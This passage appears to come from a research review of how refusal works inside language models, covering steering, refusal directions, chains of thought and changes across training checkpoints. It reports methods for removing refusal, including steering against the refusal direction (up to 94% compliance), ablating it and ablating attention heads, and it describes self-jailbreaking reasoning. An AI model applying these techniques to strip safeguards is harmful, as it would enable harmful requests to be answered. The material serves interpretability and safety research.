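The repeated steering shows how timing across layers interacts with timing across words. It turned 93% of answers into refusals when the researchers applied it at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. (These figures come from a separate sweep over layers, so the one for layer 10 differs from the 65% above.) So at each token, the harm signal has the most influence if it arrives in about the first half of the network. The change that separates refusals from answers is largest in the last layers and almost at right angles to the harm direction. That fits the separation Zhao and colleagues found between harm and refusal, and it may explain why the persona vector still had an effect so late in Llama.

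One component of Sarvam's last layer also seems to inhibit another. The feed-forward experts raise the refusal token's score, while the attention block lowers it. Halving the attention block's output turned 54% of harmful answers into refusals, with little damage to the model's general text prediction. Reducing the output to a quarter produced fewer refusals (37%) and much worse predictions, so the block does more than suppress refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar opposition in a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which doesn't write out its reasoning, but they didn't test how refusal changes during generation in that model.

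The paper attributes the gap in refusals between English and the Indian languages to late layers, where the experts associated with harm hardly overlap between English and the others. Weaker detection of harm in the Indian languages may also contribute. The harm direction was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long in English, and adding more of it restored many of the missing refusals.

### How the written reasoning affects the outcome

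A chain of thought gives the model many more chances to change course. If $c$ stands for a particular chain, the overall probability of refusal is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}, c)$$

The last factor would be the same for every chain if the model settled whether to refuse before reasoning, but if the chain determines refusal, the factor is close to 0 for some chains and close to 1 for others.

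Yamaguchi and colleagues scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and compared how much the scores varied among replies to the same prompt with how much they varied among replies from the same chain.

| Average standard deviation of scores | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
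| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this decrease would appear even if the chains had no influence, because the right-hand column uses groups of five replies and the left-hand column uses groups of up to 25. If a model complied at random in 10% of its replies, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 in groups of 25 and 0.17 in groups of five. The difference in group size could explain much of the drop in Qwen3, but not why variation nearly disappears in GPT-OSS.

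Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model wrote five chains. Ten replies were sampled from each chain. All the replies from three of the chains scored 0, and all the replies from the other two scored 1. The activations for the prompt are the same in every run, so they set only the probability of each outcome, and the sampled text determined which one occurred.

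To see how early this happens, the researchers kept longer and longer parts of a chain and let the model write the rest. They chose 32 prompts per model for which the chain clearly mattered. The outcome was often fixed after the first sentence in the distilled Llama model, while in GPT-OSS it gradually became more certain. OpenAI's training of GPT-OSS to reason about safety policies could explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and family.

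First sentences with very similar meanings could lead to opposite outcomes. In the identity theft example, an opening that described the request as somebody else's question gave an average score of 0.00 over 15 runs, while one that took up the task as the model's own gave 0.98. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. Because the researchers inserted these sentences, the wording must have affected the outcome rather than just reflected it.

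Written reasoning and internal activations can both contribute to a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model always refused. They steered against refusal while the model wrote its reasoning, its reply, both or neither, and measured how often it complied.

| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under steering |
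|---|---|---|
| Reply written without steering | 0% | 48% |
| Reply written under steering | 39% | 94% |

The two effects roughly add up (39 + 48 = 87), as expected if each accounted for part of the refusal. Without any reasoning, steering the reply produced 70% compliance, so the original reasoning had made the refusal more resistant to steering. These results come from one small model, and the most effective steering layer may differ between conditions, so the apparent addition could be a coincidence.

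Reasoning can also work against refusal without any steering. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports that after further training on harmless mathematics or programming, models' reasoning sometimes leads them not to refuse, for example by assuming that the user has good intentions. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links certain attention heads to misalignment that emerges as reasoning gets stronger.

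However, a model may make its choice before it writes the reasoning that seems to justify it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, and when steering changed the decision, the reasoning often rationalised the new one. Refusals may work the same way for prompts that nearly always get the same outcome, but Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results come from prompts whose outcomes vary more.

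### The refusal cliff

A model may answer a harmful request even after its reasoning recognises the harm. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* examines this with a probe that estimates at each token how likely the model is to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimated likelihood rose during the reasoning, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the chain of thought. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and increased refusals.

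The paper interprets the high scores as an intention to refuse, but the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so the probe may detect harm instead. The drop would then mean that the harm signal is weak or absent at the closing tokens, rather than that the model has abandoned a refusal.

The researchers next measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the probe's score at the closing tokens. A small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced harmful replies to below 10%, compared with about 32% in the two unmodified DeepSeek models on one of the test sets.

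The researchers chose these heads because they lower the probe score, so it is unsurprising that ablating them raises it. The change in the replies is better evidence that the heads matter. But a damaged model also gives fewer harmful answers, and the paper notes that ablating many heads can make generation collapse. Ablating random heads in the same layers for comparison, and counting explicit refusals, would show whether these heads specifically suppress refusal.

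*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a different drop, at the first generated token. The study compared three distilled reasoning models with instruct models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the instruct models. The two kinds of model had fairly similar refusal signals while reading a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the gap widened by 189% of the average signal in the Llama pair, 100% in the larger Qwen pair and only 20% in the smaller one.

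This early drop is easier to explain, because an instruct model's first word often begins a refusal, while the reasoning models nearly always start with a word such as "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. The measured signal may therefore fall when the next word isn't part of a refusal, without the model becoming any less likely to refuse. A low start also fits the later rise reported in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, although the two studies use different measures.

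The first word still affects what follows. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word reduced harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen model. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better. However, Kazei found that a forced refusal opening often failed to produce a refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. The results may differ because a safety-related word at the start of a chain of thought gives the model a topic to reason about, while a reply that starts with "As" or "No" can continue into almost any answer.

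### One decision or a renewed tendency

In chat models without a chain of thought, refusal can look like a decision made once. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", ordinary text prediction makes helpful instructions unlikely to follow, so the refusal may continue with little further input from the components that started it.

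That pattern depends on training, though. In the same paper, training Llama 2 7B on replies that began with harmful content and then turned into refusals extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even without such training, a model can return to refusing if the template tokens that open the assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of a harmful reply. Activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless replies, while activations at the last ordinary token did not. The information about harm was evidently still available, and the model used it again once it reached tokens that normally mark the start of a reply.

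Refusal is therefore better described as a tendency that the model recomputes at each token than as a single decision. At the decision position of a chat model, the tendency can be so strong that the first few words nearly settle the outcome. In a reasoning model it may be weaker at that point, and the chain of thought can strengthen or reverse it. This limits what a map of components at the decision position can explain. For example, Frank identified gate and amplifier heads from measurements at the last prompt token, but different heads could matter when a reasoning model finishes its chain of thought and begins to reply.

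## Comparing models before and after safety training

Most of the experiments so far looked for the parts of a finished instruct model that produce its refusals, so they can't show where those parts came from. Safety training might build a refusal mechanism from nothing, or it might connect parts the base model already has, such as a signal that a request concerns burglary and the ability to write "I can't help with that", since the topic and the phrase both appear in ordinary text.

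Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. After pretraining, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation then trains it to favour better replies over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewards replies that score well. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so researchers can compare a direction in one checkpoint with a direction in the next.

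### Moral content and refusal in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral subspace through 25 published checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo-3 7B. After 1,000 training steps, the subspace's cosine similarity with its final pretrained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it had reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757, where it stayed through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

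Refusal developed differently, with only a weak precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson used the mean difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the decision position, as the closest candidate for a precursor. Its cosine with the instruct model's refusal direction was 0.155 (95% interval 0.147–0.162), an angle of 81 degrees. This was low, but above 0.070, the 95th percentile for random directions with matching variance.

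Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low value. Over 13 late checkpoints, the precursor settled into a stable form of its own, while its cosine with the finished refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. It therefore wasn't still developing into that direction when pretraining ended.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but only the 0.155 comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A fairer comparison for the 0.155 is 0.757. That gap is still large enough to rule out the simplest alternative, that fine-tuning rotated every direction, including refusal, by the same 40 degrees.

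However, the moral subspace comes from activations at the words of the text, while the refusal direction comes from activations at the chat template. Pretraining does little to teach a base model what the template means, so fine-tuning may change activations there more than elsewhere, regardless of what they represent. Researchers could check this by tracking how an unrelated contrast, such as food versus technology, changes at the same template token.

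The precursor also probably doesn't represent refusal. A base model rarely refuses, so a contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly captures harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm and refusal point in different directions even within one instruct model. A low cosine between the precursor and the finished direction therefore shows that the finished direction isn't just the base model's harm signal at that position. Refusal could still depend on that signal if later components convert it into a new direction.

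If training added refusal separately from the inherited moral content, removing the refusal direction should leave moral judgement intact. In OLMo-3, removing it cut refusals on one set of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero, while accuracy on 48 moral scenarios went from 75% to 79%. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, yet accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, and removing random directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Separate addition therefore fits the OLMo-3 results better than the Llama results.

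### Moving directions between checkpoints

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, but not how they affect a model's behavior. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction from one checkpoint works in another. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruct version, and Tülu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. They ablated each direction on 100 harmful requests, added it on 100 harmless ones, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal phrase.

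| Direction from | Tested in | Harmful requests refused, before and after ablation | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| Base | Tülu 3 SFT | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Base | Instruct | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Instruct | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |

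Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly to later models. The ablation results support this, since removing the base direction barely affected either trained model. The 85% result fits the conclusion less well, because adding the base direction made Tülu refuse most harmless requests. Tülu can therefore turn that signal into a refusal even though it doesn't normally depend on it. The 8% in the instruct model may partly reflect the length of the added vector, which the researchers didn't adjust.

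The Tülu direction worked well in Meta's model, although the two models were trained separately and share only their base. The base model may influence where training puts refusal, or the two developers may have trained on similar refusals.

A direction for truthfulness transferred much better. The base model's direction steered true-or-false answers in both trained models about as well as their own directions did. It came from the last prompt token, so fine-tuning doesn't change everything at the end of a prompt. However, these prompts were lists of worked examples, a format that base models handle well. Du and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing how it ranks possible next words, were largely the same before and after training.

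Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed one model, OLMo-2 1B, through its five published stages. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its harmful-minus-harmless direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and its refusal direction already pointed almost the same way as the final model's. But ablating that direction prevented far fewer refusals at this stage than after preference optimisation.

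The Llama results look similar, with ablation lowering refusals by 20 points in Tülu and 97 in the instruct model. Supervised fine-tuning may leave a model with several ways to refuse, and later training may concentrate refusal on one of them, but this is only a guess. Labunets warns that the stages differ in data and training history as well as method, and Meta's model isn't a later stage of Tülu.

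### Neurons and learned features

Herring and colleagues, who studied neurons, argue for a seemingly opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning changes the function of an existing structure. They searched both base and instruct models for neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last three layers contained 82% of the top 200 neurons in the base model and 87% in the instruct model. The figures for Qwen2.5 3B were 72.5% and 58%, respectively.

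Changing these neurons had different effects in the instruct and base models. The small Llama instruct model refused when asked how to pick a lock. It began to answer when the researchers silenced the neurons, and refused in stronger terms when they doubled the neurons' activations. The base model just repeated the question. Silencing the neurons or doubling their activations changed what it wrote about locks but never produced a refusal.

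Silencing the neurons is a weak test in base models because these models rarely refuse. Before silencing, the eight base models refused between 2% and 35% of 100 harmful requests, which often left almost nothing to reduce. The two largest had more refusals to reduce, and silencing seemed to have an effect on them. Refusals fell from 35% to 21% in the base version of Qwen2.5 72B and from 12% to 3% in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. These drops are smaller than in the matching instruct models, but they don't fit the claim that the neurons have no effect on refusal before fine-tuning.

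Doubling the activations is more informative because a low refusal rate has plenty of room to rise. But a base model that isn't writing an assistant's reply has little reason to refuse. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B's base model refused 4% of requests in this study and 21% in Du and colleagues' study. A fairer experiment would first show the base model a few exchanges in which an assistant answers some questions and declines others, then change the neurons' activations.

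It is also unclear how much structure survives fine-tuning. The tests with capital cities and verb agreement showed that the concentration in late layers isn't specific to refusal. The base and instruct lists share only 17 of 200 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5 3B. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 200 from Llama's last three layers would share about two. But most of each instruct list is new, and some of the turnover may be noise. Comparing lists from two sets of prompts in the same model would show how much is noise.

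Researchers can also compare the models' learned features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base vector is close to zero, the feature is specific to the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) lists several such features related to refusal. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, others respond to sensitive content or stereotypes, and one responds when the model has refused. A new feature can still combine older ones, as the general "harmful request" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do.

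### New links between old parts

"Newly built" and "repurposed" needn't contradict each other, because a direction and a set of neurons are different things. Suppose one neuron writes along the first axis of a two-dimensional residual stream and another along the second. In the base model, harmful prompts raise their activations by 3 and 0.5, so the mean difference is $(3, 0.5)$. After fine-tuning, the increases are 0.5 and 3. The cosine between the two directions is

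$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 3}{3^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{3}{9.25} \approx 0.32$$

The direction has turned by 71 degrees, although the neurons and what they write are unchanged. Conversely, new neurons can write along an old direction.

This could reconcile the two conclusions, but the neuron data don't show that it does. If fine-tuning had mainly reweighted the same neurons, the base and instruct lists should overlap more. The evidence for repurposing is stronger for the stages before and after the refusal direction. Moral content forms during pretraining and persists afterward, and recognition features from a base model's autoencoder affect knowledge refusals in the chat version of Gemma. For the later stage, Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal directions from instruct models also worked in the corresponding base models. A base model can therefore already turn such a signal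 into a written refusal.

Safety training most plausibly builds a new link between a signal of harm and a way of declining, both of which largely exist before it. No single study has tested this whole account. The direction results come mainly from OLMo and Llama, and the neuron lists come from other Llama models and Qwen. Recent base models may also have been pretrained on many chatbot refusals, in which case they had already learned some of what safety training teaches.

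### The effect of the training objective

If training builds the link, different kinds of training might build different links. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways, using ordinary example replies, replies preceded by written reasoning about safety, or ORPO, a preference optimisation method that learns from pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

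In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually through the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle or later layers after the other two methods.

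The components that mattered depended on the base model as well as the training method. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three training methods. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over the tested components, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few late MLPs, one of which worked against refusal. In Llama, the attention head with the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning (−0.33) opposed refusal under all three methods, though less strongly after training with reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). This overlap suggests that the head already had some relevant role in the base model and that each method kept it to a different degree.

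Some of these differences may not be due to the objective. ORPO needs paired replies, so it used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The resulting models also differed in how well they refused. On one set of harmful prompts, the Llama versions gave harmful replies to 34% after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. Every run used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results of each method would vary between seeds.

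Training with reasoning may also stand out because the resulting model, like the distilled reasoning models, doesn't begin its output with a refusal. That alone should make its activations at the decision position differ.

Labunets gives a mathematical reason to expect the opening words to matter. Let $h$ be the final vector at the decision position, $w_t$ the vector that turns it into the logit of token $t$, and $r$ the first token of the refusal in the training data. The gradient of the training loss for that token is

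$$\nabla_h L = \sum_t p_t w_t - w_r$$

Training moves $h$ against this gradient, towards $w_r$ and away from the vectors of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", every example pushes $h$ towards the same vector. This could explain why a single direction controls refusal so well in many models.

To measure how concentrated such changes are, Labunets used the stable rank of a matrix $M$ with one row per prompt:

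$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is its total squared size divided by the part along its strongest direction. It is 1 if all rows lie along one line and 4 if they spread equally over four perpendicular directions. In OLMo-2 1B, the differences between harmful prompts and the harmless average had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

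Labunets then trained the instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens, and compared each version at the point where it first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank and made ablating a single direction less effective. This supports the proposed cause, but the model could already refuse before this training. The experiment therefore shows how new examples reshape refusal, but not whether the same process created the original direction. Labunets also doubts that varied openings alone would protect a model.

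Pretraining data also affects how a model refuses after safety training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, their refusal rates were within a few points of each other. They then diverged under the same preference optimisation, and the ratio of variation between versions to variation within them rose from 3.3 to 16.4. The version with safety data in that last stretch refused harmful requests most consistently. Differences in pretraining may therefore not affect refusal until preference optimisation, and comparing models only after supervised fine-tuning would miss them.
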